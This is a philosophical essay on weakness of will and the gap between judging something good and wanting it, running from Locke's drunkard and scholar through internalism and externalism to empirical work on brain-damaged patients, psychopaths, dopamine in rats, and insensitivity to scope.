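It is also unclear what makes people stop and think, which was Fraser's worry about suspension. Tito Magri, whose view Sasaki discusses in *On happiness in Locke's decision-making theory*, answers that a general desire for happiness does. Sasaki argues that this desire is always at work, and that even hunger moves people only because pain is incompatible with happiness. But the drunkard still goes to the tavern, though he wants to be happy as much as anyone.

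Viljanen favours Shelley Weinberg's view that the power to suspend desires comes in degrees and that education can strengthen it. Suspension would then be partly a habit, which the drunkard may never have acquired. A person who does suspend a desire may still judge badly. Rickless (2023), in *Locke on Free Will and Epistemic Responsibility*, argues that Locke cannot explain why people are responsible for how they judge during suspension, and that this undermines his account of their responsibility for what they then do.

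Locke's next remedy is *contemplation*. He says that hunger, tiredness and the rest keep pushing an absent good aside until "due, and repeated contemplation" has brought it nearer to the mind and raised some desire for it (§45). The word "repeated" is hard to explain if all that is missing is a judgement. Once the drunkard has concluded that he can't be happy without his health, he learns nothing by going over it again. He might need reminding, since Locke does warn against letting a great good slip out of our thoughts (§53), but Locke wants more than a reminder. He wants the thought to leave behind a *relish*, or taste, for the good. Contemplation seems to work by changing how someone feels about a good whose value he already knows.

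The remaining remedy is practice. In the first edition Locke had denied that people can choose what pleases them, but in §69 he says they can change it. A man may neglect bread or tobacco because he doesn't like them, though Locke thought both could be good for the health. If he is persuaded by reasoning to try them, he comes to like them with use. The thought of getting well can help someone swallow a nasty medicine, but people come to enjoy an activity mainly by doing it. Locke says that consideration will change tastes "in some cases", and practice and custom "in most".

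Habit can do harm in the same way. Locke thinks that fashion, education and custom often give people bad tastes, and that each visit to the tavern makes the next one more likely. Moauro and Rickless therefore conclude that thinking will not be enough for the drunkard, who has to change what he enjoys by changing how he lives. Locke is also willing to blame people for their tastes, which weakens Leisinger's complaint that Moauro and Rickless turn akrasia into a failure of taste. Locke writes in §56 that a man who chooses badly through haste "has vitiated his own palate" and must answer for the consequences.

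Locke comes closest to answering the question in §57, where he says that desires for absent goods depend on both "the judgment we make, and the relish we have". His two examples show why he needs both. The scholar has enjoyed wine, so he has some relish for it, but he doesn't judge that he needs it. The drunkard judges that he needs sobriety, but has little relish for a sober evening. On the simplest reading, judgement determines whether someone wants a good at all, relish affects how much they want it, and habit is the main way people acquire relish.

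Locke gives no rule for combining judged worth and relish, but suppose that desire equals judged worth multiplied by relish, a number from 0 to 1. If the drunkard judges sobriety to be worth 100 and has a relish of 0.1 for it, his desire for it is 10, which is weaker than a thirst of 20. To overcome that thirst by argument alone, he would have to persuade himself that sobriety is worth more than 200. He could also overcome it by raising his relish to just over 0.2. But if each visit to the tavern adds 1 to his thirst, it will reach 50 after thirty visits, and he will need a relish of more than 0.5 if he still judges sobriety to be worth 100.

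Sober evenings should weaken his thirst and make sobriety more pleasant. But he won't enjoy the first few, and to get through them he has only his judgement, a weak desire and whatever power he has to hold off.

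## Can anyone sincerely judge something good and feel no pull towards it?

Locke's drunkard thinks sobriety far better than drink but wants the drink more. Donald Davidson's *How is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970) gives two principles that seem to rule this out. The first is that people who judge one action better than another want to do it more, and the second is that they do what they want more if they think they are free to. If both are true, a drunkard who thinks he is free to stay sober will do so.

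The man with the bad back is another difficult case. If he judges outright that the unreliable treatment is the better choice but still wants the holiday more, then Davidson's link between judging and wanting is false.

Davidson knew that the link was easy to doubt, since people often don't want to do what they think they ought. He suspected that such people are using "ought" or "want" in a special sense. By "ought" they may mean only what their community's usual standards require, or they may use "want" only for what attracts them personally. But he conceded that he could hardly prove this without assuming what was in dispute.

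He also denied that the problem is mainly about temptation. In his example, a man has just settled into bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong and getting up may spoil his sleep, so he judges that he would do better to stay in bed. But his feeling that he ought to brush them overcomes him, and he gets up.

To explain how this can happen, Davidson compared deciding what to do with forecasting the weather. A falling barometer makes rain likely and a red sky at night makes it unlikely, but someone who sees both can't conclude that it will almost certainly rain and almost certainly won't. Each piece of evidence supports a forecast only relative to that evidence. Davidson thought reasons for acting work the same way. When a person judges an action better "all things considered", he is judging what his reasons support overall, and concluding outright that the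 action is better is a further step. Only the outright conclusion has to match what he wants most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the weak-willed person to Hercule Poirot, who can see that the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard is guilty.

The weak-willed person does not contradict himself, though Davidson thought him irrational for not doing what his reasons as a whole favoured. Davidson's solution is close to Glauser's reading of Locke, in which the drunkard's last judgement favours the tavern.

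Some people, however, seem to reach the outright conclusion and still act against it. Michael Bratman describes Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." Davidson would have to say that Sam is mistaken about his own judgement, but unlike Poirot, Sam isn't waiting for more evidence. According to *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980), Davidson only rephrased the problem, and we should give up the claim that judging something better means wanting it more.

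### Valuing and wanting

If that link fails, something other than judgement must help determine how strongly people want things. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, argued that people have several independent sources of motivation. Hunger, anger, fear and upbringing produce desires whether or not the person thinks well of what he desires. A man who learned as a child that divorce is always wrong may still shrink from it when he no longer sees any reason to stay married. What someone "most wants" can therefore mean either what he desires most strongly or what he ranks highest, and these may differ.

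In some of Watson's examples, people want things they don't value at all. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. He sees no good in the injury, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh. More often, people value what they want but want it out of proportion to its worth. Alfred Mele proposed as a general truth that the strength of a want may not match how much the person values its object. For example, a reward close at hand may move someone more than he thinks it should. This describes the drunkard well, since his wine is ready tonight and his poverty is some years off.

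Neither kind of case is quite like Locke's scholar, who admits that wine is a great pleasure but doesn't want it. Watson seems to rule out such a person. He writes that to think a thing good is at the same time to desire it, and that if a supposed value never inclined someone to act in suitable circumstances, this would be evidence against his really holding it. On this view, someone can desire a thing much less than he thinks it's worth, but he must desire it to some degree.

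But Watson is mainly concerned with a person's own values, which he describes as the principles and ends that the person would, in a cool and honest moment, say define a good and fulfilling life. The scholar would not include wine among them. Watson also points out that people value some activities, such as eating, only when they have an appetite for them. The scholar may value wine in this way, thinking it well worth having for anyone who feels like it. If so, his lack of desire is no evidence that he is insincere.

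### Can a belief move anyone by itself?

Watson took his view from Plato and contrasted it with that of the Scottish philosopher David Hume. Plato held that reason judges how good things are and that these judgements themselves motivate us. Hume thought reason could discover what is true and work out how to get what a person already wants, but could not give him anything to want. He therefore wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that it is not contrary to reason for someone to prefer what he admits is his own lesser good.

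Modern followers of Hume defend the view by comparing what beliefs and desires are for. If you believe there is milk in the fridge and find none, you should drop the belief. A desire for milk can survive the discovery and may send you to the shop. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while desires lead people to change the world to fit them, so it is hard to see how one mental state could do both. Margaret Little replied that one state could do both if the belief and the desire were about different things. A good person might, in a single state of mind, believe that a state of affairs ought to be promoted and desire to bring it about.

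Humeans also argue that belief alone doesn't motivate, because people who share a belief can act differently. Two people may both think it a duty to contribute to famine relief, but only one writes a cheque to Oxfam. If the belief were enough to move people, it should have moved both. Their opponents answer that the person who doesn't give may have a stronger competing motive or may differ in some further belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dispute as unresolved, partly because it is unclear whether evidence about people or analysis of the concepts should settle it.

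Hume's view explains how the scholar can believe that wine is good without wanting it, but does not show that such a person is possible. Even if that view is correct, human beings might all have a standing desire for whatever they believe good, or judging something good might not be a belief at all. Some philosophers have argued that moral judgements are not beliefs, because moral judgements always motivate and beliefs alone never do. Readers have usually taken Hume to be committed to this argument, although Radcliffe (2006) maintains that Hume's account of the mind allows a moral judgement both to be a belief and to motivate. Either way, the argument depends on the premise that moral judgements always motivate, which is what internalists and externalists disagree about.

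### Internalism and externalism

Suikkanen (2023), in *Normative Judgments, Motivation, and Evolution*, distinguishes several forms of internalism, which have different implications for a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In this case, a woman has worked for twenty years to help the sick and poor because she judged that she ought to. She decides she has done enough and loses all motivation to continue, but still thinks she morally ought to. She isn't depressed, and she uses the word "ought" as she always did.

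| View | If someone judges that she ought to do something | Verdict on the aid worker |
|---|---|---|
| Strong internalism | She wants to do it more than anything else | She no longer really thinks she ought to |
| Weak internalism | She has some motivation to do it, perhaps very little | She must still have a trace of motivation, or not mean what she says |
| Conditional internalism | She has some motivation, unless she is irrational, depressed or impaired in some other way | If she has none, something is wrong with her |
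| Deferred internalism | She has some motivation, or related judgements have moved her or her community | Her judgement is genuine, because judgements like it moved her for twenty years |
| Externalism | She is moved only if she also has a suitable desire | Her judgement is genuine and she has lost the desire |

Hardly anyone defends strong internalism, because weakness of will is so common. Conditional internalism is much more popular, but its conditions can make it trivial. The philosopher Adina Roskies objects that if being "rational" means wanting to do what one judges best, it is true by definition that rational people want to do it. Deferred internalism allows for the aid worker, but it is hard to distinguish from the externalist view that people who make moral judgements usually care about acting on them.

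### Smith's argument from changes of mind

Externalists need to explain why people's motives follow their moral judgements as often as they do. Michael Smith, the best-known defender of conditional internalism, argued in 1994 that they have no acceptable explanation. Suppose Jones thinks abortion is wrong and joins protests outside a clinic, but Thomson then persuades her that abortion is permissible. If Jones is a good and strong-willed person, we would expect her to stop protesting. Internalists can say that her new judgement changed her motives, as such judgements do in any rational person. Smith thought that externalists could explain the change only by saying that Jones has a general desire to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be.

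Smith found the bare desire to do what is right unattractive. Good people care about justice and about the welfare of those they love for their own sake. If Jones comes to think that she should do more for her elderly father, she ought to start caring about how he is. On the view Smith attributes to externalists, she cares about doing right, and about helping her father only because it is right. Smith called this "a fetish or moral vice".

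Externalists have several replies. David Copp points out that someone can want to do what is right and also care about her father directly. He adds that people might be disposed to want each thing they come to judge right, without a general desire to do what is right. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir thinks a general desire is involved, but describes it as a concern to be moral, which includes being honest, fair and kind. This concern helps a person get from judging that she ought to do something to wanting to do it, and she need not be thinking about the concern at the time. The new desire can later become independent of it. Someone who first visits a lonely neighbour because he thinks he should may end up going because he likes her.

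Copp also doubts that people's motives follow their judgements as closely as Smith supposes. An externalist only needs these desires to be as common and dependable as the pattern they are meant to explain. Smith's example can't show more than this, because he restricts it to good and strong-willed people, whose motives already follow their judgements. Sarah Stroud raises a harder problem. If judgement and motivation are connected only by accident, there could be a world of agents who never did what they judged they had most reason to do. It is hard to see why anyone would say those agents make such judgements at all. But an externalist could admit this and still deny that every judgement has to move the person who makes it.

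### Indifference, bitterness and exhaustion

Much of the debate is about the *amoralist*, someone who makes moral judgements but is entirely unmoved by them. In Svavarsdóttir's example, Virginia has risked her social position to help a politically persecuted stranger. She meets Patrick, who could give similar help at no apparent risk but hasn't tried. He readily agrees with her moral assessment, but says wearily that he has no inclination to concern himself with strangers.

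Internalists reply that Patrick doesn't mean what he says, or is reporting what other people call right, or hasn't fully grasped the moral words he uses. Externalists answer that we can easily imagine him meaning it, and Russ Shafer-Landau adds that a single judgement made without any motivation to act on it would refute unconditional internalism. Sackris (2021) observes in *Famine, Affluence, and Amorality* that whether people find Patrick believable tends to depend on which view they already hold. Psychopaths and some patients with brain damage may be real amoralists, but philosophers dispute whether their judgements are genuine.

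Michael Stocker's *Desiring the Bad* (1979) offers more ordinary cases. The University of Notre Dame's *Weakness of the will and the appearance of the good* (2008) reprints his discussion of a politician who believes it would be good to help certain people but, bitter at how he has been treated, no longer wants to. Stocker rejects the suggestion that the politician is pursuing another good, such as his own peace of mind, because he would then have to think his peace of mind better than all the good he could do, which is implausibly selfish. His dislike of these people is enough to explain why he doesn't want to help them.

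Stocker thought that whether people want what they judge good depends on their mood, energy and interest. Depression can take away a person's motivation without changing his view of what is good. Smith accepts this and treats depression as one of the conditions under which the link between judgement and desire fails, whereas Shafer-Landau takes the same failure as evidence for externalism. If Yu is right that depression only masks people's desires, the link may not have failed.

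Sergio Tenenbaum's explanation of weariness keeps desire closer to judgement. In *Appearances of the Good*, he argues that a person suffering from *accidie*, or listlessness, thinks some apparent goods count only under certain conditions. A man in mourning, for instance, might see that a party would be delightful but think this gives him no reason to go while he grieves. This may well be true of some people, but Bratman's Sam doesn't seem to think that his misery cancels his reasons for staying sober.

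### "This is a great good" and "I ought to do this"

The scholar is neither depressed nor bitter, and nobody needs to doubt his sincerity. He seems much less puzzling than Patrick because he judges only that something is a great good, while most internalists focus on judgements about what one ought to do.

There is a good reason to treat the two differently. When someone concludes "I ought to go now", that is supposed to settle what to do. If she then feels no inclination to go, it is natural to ask whether she meant it. Judging that the Icelandic sagas are great literature doesn't settle whether to read them this evening. In *Moral Judgments and Motivation*, Vigani (2016) makes a similar distinction within morality, arguing that a judgement is sure to motivate only if it concerns what the person should do in her actual situation. "It is good to be generous" doesn't meet this requirement,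 and neither does a student's verdict on an imaginary case in an ethics class.

Suikkanen's evolutionary argument for a close link between judgement and motivation also fits "ought" better than "good". He suggests that people evolved to make such judgements because doing so helped them plan and cooperate. Hunters who agree on who should chase the animals and who should release the traps will catch more if each is then motivated to do his part. Suikkanen argues that judgements serve this purpose more reliably if they motivate people directly than if they need the help of a separate desire. He includes "good" among the words he has in mind, but a hunter would gain little from wanting everything he recognised as good, and might plan worse if he were drawn to all of it at once.

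A defender of the link between judgement and desire could say that people feel slightly drawn to everything they judge good, so the scholar would choose wine if it were free and he had nothing else to do. He may well, but Locke describes a man who has enjoyed wine and never sought more, and a desire too weak ever to affect what he does would hardly matter to Locke's account.

In modern terms, Locke is an externalist about the judgement "this is a great good", because he thinks a person can accept it and feel no desire for that good. He comes closer to internalism about "I need this to be happy". Rickless and Moauro now read him as holding that this second judgement always produces some desire, though possibly too little to move the person to act, which is a weak form of internalism.

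### Students who agree with Singer

Philosophy teachers often see people accept a moral conclusion and do nothing about it. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries ought to give up small luxuries to save the lives of the very poor. He reasoned that if you would ruin your trousers to pull a drowning child from a pond, you should make comparable sacrifices for children starving far away. Sackris points out to his students that they could replace a five-dollar latte with a 25-cent cup of coffee and give away the other $4.75.

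Many of the students agree, but very few seem to change anything, even though they could donate by phone as soon as the class ends. When Sackris asks at the next class whether anyone has given up their latte for famine relief, he hears a chorus of noes.

Sackris thinks internalists have three ways to explain this, and none of them satisfies him. The students may be irrational, but then nearly everyone would be irrational too. They may not be making real moral judgements, but teachers don't draw that conclusion when a class condemns torture. Or they may be motivated too weakly to act. He finds this the most plausible, and the students squirm when he mentions what they spend their money on. But he sees no way to test it, and Elinor Mason has argued that an internalism this weak hardly differs from externalism.

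Sackris thinks externalists do little better, since they have to explain why the same students would rush to save a child in front of them. He notes that externalists choose examples like Patrick, who ignores distant strangers. They don't describe a professor who judges that he should rescue his neighbour's drowning child but feels no inclination to, and walks on because he is late for his lecture. Sackris concludes that moral judgements may not all relate to motivation in the same way.

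His evidence is a teacher's impression of his own classes, and some students may have given money without saying so. The students also seem to make a weaker judgement about famine than about the pond. They call it seriously wrong to leave the drowning child, and some would jail a person who did. They say that it would be good to help with famine and that people ought to, but rarely that it is seriously wrong not to. Many of them may therefore be closer to Locke's scholar than to Patrick, recognising a great good without having concluded that they themselves must act on it today.

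### Making a good part of oneself

Vigani draws on the psychologist Augusto Blasi to explain what such people lack. In Blasi's model, people gradually choose which values to make part of their idea of who they are. One person may see herself above all as fair, another as loyal, and morality may hardly figure in how a third sees himself. Someone who thinks an action is right may then judge that she must do it to remain true to herself, which Blasi calls a *judgement of responsibility*. If she thinks of herself as honest and a cashier gives her too much change, she will feel that she has to return the extra money, because if she kept it she would have to face the possibility that she isn't the person she thought she was.

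Vigani argues that these judgements always motivate, while other moral judgements only sometimes do. A bystander can think that someone should help the man on the ground without feeling any need to help him himself. The model also covers the changes of mind that Smith described. A woman who thinks of herself as benevolent arranges for part of her pay to go to a charity, learns that the charity is dishonest, and immediately cancels the payments. Her idea of herself hasn't changed, but giving to this charity no longer fits it.

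The evidence for Blasi's model is limited. Anne Colby and William Damon studied adults with exceptional moral commitment and found that morality was more central to how these people saw themselves than it is for most adults. The participants also said that they felt they had to act as they did, and that doing so took no great effort. These findings fit the model, but years of acting well may have shaped how the participants saw themselves, rather than the reverse.

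Blasi's model closely resembles Locke's happiness condition. In both, people can acknowledge a good without being moved, and are moved only when something seems necessary to them. Locke requires the good to seem necessary to the person's happiness, which he measures in pleasure and pain, while Blasi requires the action to seem necessary to the person's integrity. A woman who reports a close friend for fraud may expect to be less happy afterwards and do it anyway, because she couldn't otherwise respect herself. Locke could say that she is escaping the greater pain of guilt, but she would feel guilty only because she already cared about being honest, just as Molyneux would have been wretched about his son only because he already loved him.

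Locke's account also applies to any absent good, even one a person can do nothing to bring about, such as a cure for an incurable ache, whereas a judgement of responsibility is always about an action open to the person now. And since Blasi was explaining moral behaviour, his model does not directly apply to whether a scholar wants wine. It would fit the epicure better when he opens a book out of shame, if he is ashamed of being an ignorant man.

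Vigani's claim that judgements of responsibility always motivate may be true only by definition. Blasi describes responsibility as a felt compulsion to act, so a person who felt no compulsion would not count as having made the judgement. Vigani recognises that externalists will also attribute the motivation to the desire to remain true to oneself. She replies that the judgement never fails to motivate, and that this is more than externalists would accept.

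She allows that weak-willed people may make the judgement but have a stronger desire to do something else. But she suggests that some of them never fully make the judgement. Someone who thinks she ought to pay her library fine may add that she can do it tomorrow, and so judge only that it would be good to pay at some point. Locke's drunkard may be doing something similar when he promises himself on the way to the tavern that this is the last time.

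## What do studies of people show about knowing without wanting?

Patrick, an imagined man, agrees that he ought to help strangers but has no inclination to. Philosophers find it easier to believe that such a person could exist if their theory already allows for him. Since the early 2000s, some have looked for evidence from real people, especially patients with damage to the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, the lower middle part of the front of the brain.

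### Patients who know which cards are bad

The most famous such patient is Phineas Gage, an American railway worker. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron bar through the front of his head. As Bechara (2003) recounts in *Risky Business*, Gage kept his intelligence, memory and speech but became irresponsible and untrustworthy. Modern patients with similar damage do well on intelligence tests, yet they choose friends and partners badly, lose money, and repeat these mistakes.

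Antoine Bechara and his colleagues at the University of Iowa designed a card game to reproduce this problem in the laboratory. In the *Iowa gambling task*, a player receives $2,000 in play money and picks cards one at a time from four decks. The game ends after 100 cards, but the player doesn't know this. Each card from decks A and B wins $100, but occasional penalties total $1,250 per ten cards, so the player loses $250 overall. Each card from decks C and D wins only $50, but the penalties total $250 per ten cards, so the player gains $250.

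Bechara, Hanna Damasio, Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio reported their best-known experiment with this game in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). Ten healthy people and six patients played, and the experimenters regularly stopped the game to ask the players what they thought was going on. They also measured how well each player's skin conducted electricity, which increases when emotion makes people sweat slightly. The healthy players began to react before they picked a risky card, while the patients reacted only after winning or losing. Three of the six patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

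The researchers propose that healthy people have a bodily emotional reaction when they consider an option that has hurt them before. They call this reaction a *somatic marker* and think it can steer people even when they don't notice it. On their view, the three patients had the knowledge they needed but lacked this reaction.

A patient who says that deck C is better and then picks from deck A seems to be a clear case of akrasia. But there were only three such patients, and they may not all have had the same problem. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) point out that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex has no sharp borders, and that damage to it covers overlapping but different areas in different patients.

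Healthy people also pick from decks they know to be bad. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) had 40 students play the game and gave half of them a much more detailed questionnaire. This half knew about the good decks earlier than the Iowa team had thought, and they named a good deck more reliably than they chose one. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, welcoming this as further evidence that knowing what to do does not guarantee doing it.

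But a student may pick from a bad deck to see whether it has improved, or because a big win is more fun, and he loses no real money by doing so. If he thinks a bit of exploring is worthwhile, he isn't acting against his judgement. The same may be true of some of the patients, though it is harder to believe of someone who keeps exploring until the money runs out.

Maia and McClelland also offered a different explanation, that the patients may learn to prefer the bad decks because these look best at first, and then be unable to stop choosing them. One of the bad decks pays out nine times before it takes away $1,250. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation by shuffling the cards so that the bad decks no longer started well, and their patients then did about as well as healthy people. In an earlier study by Edmund Rolls and colleagues, patients with damage in a nearby area learned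 to touch one pattern on a screen and avoid another. When the experimenters swapped the patterns, the patients could say that the rule had changed, but kept following the old one.

Bechara and colleagues answered that stopping a habit itself requires an emotional signal. They added that patients do leave a bad deck after a loss, as healthy people do, but return to it sooner and more often. They had earlier described the patients as blind to the future. Patients still chose badly in a version of the game where the good decks begin with heavy penalties and pay off later. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*, a review from 2025, explains that this version was meant to test whether patients are simply too fond of rewards or too little bothered by losses.

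But blindness to the future is an odd explanation for the results of the original game. Maia and McClelland point out that each penalty arrives as soon as the player turns over the card. Even someone who cared only about the next card would do best to avoid the bad decks.

On either explanation, the damage seems to affect how people get from knowing which option is better to choosing it. It is much less clear that the patients lack the desire to win. The man who keeps touching the wrong pattern may want the points as much as anyone. If so, his problem is more like a slip than like the scholar's indifference to wine.

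The game has also been used to study people who resemble Locke's drunkard. Bechara reports that 63% of people dependent on alcohol or stimulants scored within the patients' range, compared with 27% of healthy people. Those who had kept a job tended to do better. But he says that people with addictions often deny or don't realise that they have a problem. Locke's drunkard knows he has one, so a person who doesn't would be a poor example of someone acting against his own judgement. And since more than a quarter of healthy people score as badly as the patients, a low score is weak evidence that anything is wrong in the brain.

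### Do the patients' moral judgements move them?

The philosopher Adina Roskies thought these patients could settle the dispute between internalists and externalists. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), she described them as "walking counterexamples" to the internalist claim that anyone who judges an action right has at least some motivation to do it. They answer moral questions as other people do and reason about them at a normal level, but often don't act accordingly. Their skin also doesn't react to emotionally charged material, which she took as evidence that they aren't motivated. Her argument requires patients who have no motivation at all to do what they judge right.

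Michael Cholbi replied that the patients might not believe what they say. Perhaps they can work out what would follow from a moral principle without accepting it, as an atheist can work out what the Bible forbids. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, answered that this ability would not be enough to produce their answers. Someone who accepts only that selling people is wrong if enslaving them is wrong can't say whether selling people is wrong. To answer as others do, the patients must accept some moral claims outright. Cholbi might say that they only suppose these claims to be true, but then he has to explain why damage that leaves their other knowledge intact would turn moral beliefs into suppositions.

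Roskies proposes that people need this part of the brain to acquire moral concepts but not to keep them, and that damage in adulthood disconnects moral thinking from the systems that produce emotion and action. She compares the patients to people with damage to the hippocampus, who can't form new memories of events but still know who they are. Her explanation fits the finding that people injured in early childhood have trouble learning moral concepts.

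Her reply to Cholbi is good, but it defends only the claim that the patients have moral beliefs. The evidence that they have no motivation is weaker. Most people pay their bills without sweating, so a flat skin response doesn't show that someone has no inclination to act. Failing to act doesn't show it either, since a person may want to keep a promise but want something else more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people injured in childhood can be violent, while those injured as adults generally aren't. The adults' moral judgements may still be restraining them, or they may just be keeping to habits they formed before the injury.

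Leary (2017), in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths*, argues that the patients are motivated, but less than other people. In her view, they form weaker judgements about what they ought to do when they are deciding how to act, and so they follow their desire for larger and quicker rewards. If she is right, their judgement and motivation have weakened together, and there may be little gap between them. Her view would not explain the patient who can say firmly which deck is bad, although his judgement is about cards and not about what he morally ought to do.

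The patients also ruin their own finances and careers, and some researchers think they have no specifically moral problem. Locke's happiness condition says that people are moved by what they take to be necessary to their own happiness. A patient who judged that he needed his savings to be happy, and gambled them away without unease, would therefore be a harder case for Locke than someone who neglects strangers. But to identify such a patient, an experimenter would have to ask what he thought he needed to be happy, rather than ask about slavery and stealing. Roskies herself wrote in 2007 that the evidence was inconclusive, because nobody had yet run the best tests of what these patients think and do.

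### Psychopaths and moral knowledge

Psychopaths seem to be a simpler example. They lie, steal and hurt people, apparently without guilt, and many can say that these things are wrong. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, tested 14 psychopathic offenders at a Dutch forensic hospital, along with 23 other offenders and 35 men with no criminal record. A clinician had used interviews and records to classify the offenders by traits such as callousness and impulsiveness.

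Each man read 21 dilemmas in which he could harm one person, usually to save several others. Some involved harm at a distance, such as flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley, and others involved using his hands, such as pushing a man off a footbridge. All three groups were more willing to harm someone at a distance than with their hands, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. In case the psychopaths were lying, the researchers also asked them directly how important it was to keep promises and not to steal.

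With only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a real difference. On four of the eleven dilemmas about using one's hands to harm someone for the benefit of others, the psychopaths said yes 20 to 40 percentage points more often, which is a difference of only about three to six men. The dilemmas also used the wording "Would you", so the men were reporting what they would do, not whether it would be right.

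More importantly, the study had only indirect evidence of whether the psychopaths cared: their crimes and their flat emotional responses, including levels of a stress hormone that hardly rose under pressure. But the other offenders had committed much the same crimes, and 35% of them were there for murder, compared with 29% of the psychopaths. If crimes showed that a man had no desire to do right, they would show it for both groups.

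Later studies have mostly supported the claim that psychopaths know right from wrong. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found that psychopathic traits had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual answers to moral dilemmas and 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. Squaring these figures shows that psychopathy accounts for less than 3% of the variation in people's answers and about 1% of the variation in how they reason. Even the first figure may overstate the problem, because the unusual answers included a greater willingness to sacrifice one person to save several, which many moral philosophers would endorse.

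Psychopaths don't make exactly the same moral judgements as other people, however. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) reported that direct tests had found no consistent deficit in psychopaths' moral judgement, but in their own experiment psychopathic prisoners were more forgiving of people who harmed others by accident. Some earlier studies had found that psychopaths don't properly distinguish breaking a moral rule (hitting a waiter, for example) from breaking a convention (wearing pyjamas to a restaurant). An internalist can use this to argue that they don't really grasp what "wrong" means. But prisoners who want to impress an interviewer may call everything seriously wrong even if they can tell the difference. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues removed that incentive by telling 109 prisoners that exactly half of the acts on a list were moral violations. Prisoners with more psychopathic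 traits were no worse at identifying the violations.

So most psychopaths probably know roughly what other people count as wrong. But a psychopath could pick out the correct half of the list from that knowledge alone, in which case his moral judgements would be only judgements in inverted commas. The evidence also doesn't show whether he feels no pull towards doing right, like Patrick, or a weak one that he easily ignores. To find out, researchers would need to see what psychopaths do when they would have to give up almost nothing to act well.

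### "Wanting" and "liking"

In studies of animals, Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, found that the brain handles the enjoyment of a reward separately from the pull towards it. He calls these "liking" and "wanting", and keeps the quotation marks because neither word has quite its ordinary meaning.

Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. Berridge uses these expressions to measure "liking". In experiments published from 1989 on, he and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the reward areas of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if nobody had fed them. But they licked their lips as much as ever when the experimenters put sugar water in their mouths, so they still enjoyed sugar even though they would not go and get it.

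Animals can also want a reward more without enjoying it more. In 2003 Susana Peciña, Berridge and others studied mice whose genes gave them unusually high levels of dopamine. These mice ran to a sweet reward faster and with fewer distractions than ordinary mice, but didn't seem to enjoy it more.

In a 2013 experiment, Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that the appearance of a metal lever meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats hated the water and learned to keep away from the lever. The experimenters then gave them drugs that made their bodies crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it. They "wanted" the salt although they had never "liked" it and had not yet tasted it in this new state.

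This "wanting" is one kind of motivating desire. It depends on the state of the body and is triggered by a reward or a reminder of one, like the smell of a bakery. Other desires work differently. A woman who books a dental check-up wants to have it in the sense that she will take steps to get there, but the sight of the dentist's office doesn't attract her.

Neither process is a value judgement. The rat has presumably not judged whether salt is worth having. Someone can enjoy a cigarette while thinking it does him only harm, and can judge a vaccination very good for him without enjoying it or feeling drawn to it. So although the experiments show that pleasure isn't enough for desire, they don't show that people can recognise a good without wanting it, as the term *judgement-desire gap* requires. They do make Locke's scholar easier to understand. He drinks wine with pleasure when it is in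 front of him but never goes looking for it, much like the rats with no dopamine, though his case is far less extreme.

The findings in rats also raise a doubt about Locke's advice to the drunkard. Locke thought people could come to want a good by acquiring a relish for it. If enjoyment and desire can occur separately in people as they do in rats, the drunkard might learn to enjoy sober evenings and still strongly want to go to the tavern at the usual hour. The human evidence is less direct. Some patients with Parkinson's disease start to gamble compulsively when they take drugs that imitate dopamine, as Berridge's theory predicts. But it is hard to rule out that the drugs also make gambling more enjoyable.

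### A hundred times as many birds

In the second form of the gap, a desire is weaker than the judged worth of its object. This should appear as the amount of good increases. If people's desire to save lives grew in proportion to the number at stake, they would want to save 200,000 birds a hundred times as much as 2,000.

William Desvousges and colleagues tested something like this in the early 1990s. They asked people how much they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil with nets, so that migrating birds wouldn't land in the oil and die. They told one group that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another group 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The first group was therefore offering four cents per bird, and the third less than a twentieth of a cent.

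Economists call this *insensitivity to scope*. Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and that their feelings about this picture determine how much they offer to pay. The picture doesn't include the number of birds, so that number has little effect on the amount.

The bird survey measured people's desire to help but not how much better they thought it would be to save the larger number, so it can't show that their desires fail to keep up with their judgements. David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues found in 1997 that judgements can be distorted too. They asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a grant of $10 million. When a disease threatened 15,000 people, the typical answer was 9,000 lives, or about $1,100 a life. When it threatened 290,000, the typical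 answer was 100,000 lives, or $100 a life. These answers were judgements about what would merit the money, not about what people felt like giving. If people's judgements of worth are skewed in this way, the gap between judgement and desire may be smaller than the bird study suggests.

The payments also may not measure desire. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, someone who wanted to save 2,000 birds with a strength of 80 and 200,000 birds with a strength of 88 would rather save 2,000 for certain than have a 90% chance of saving 200,000 (0.9 × 88 = 79.2). Presumably hardly anyone who cares about birds would choose that.

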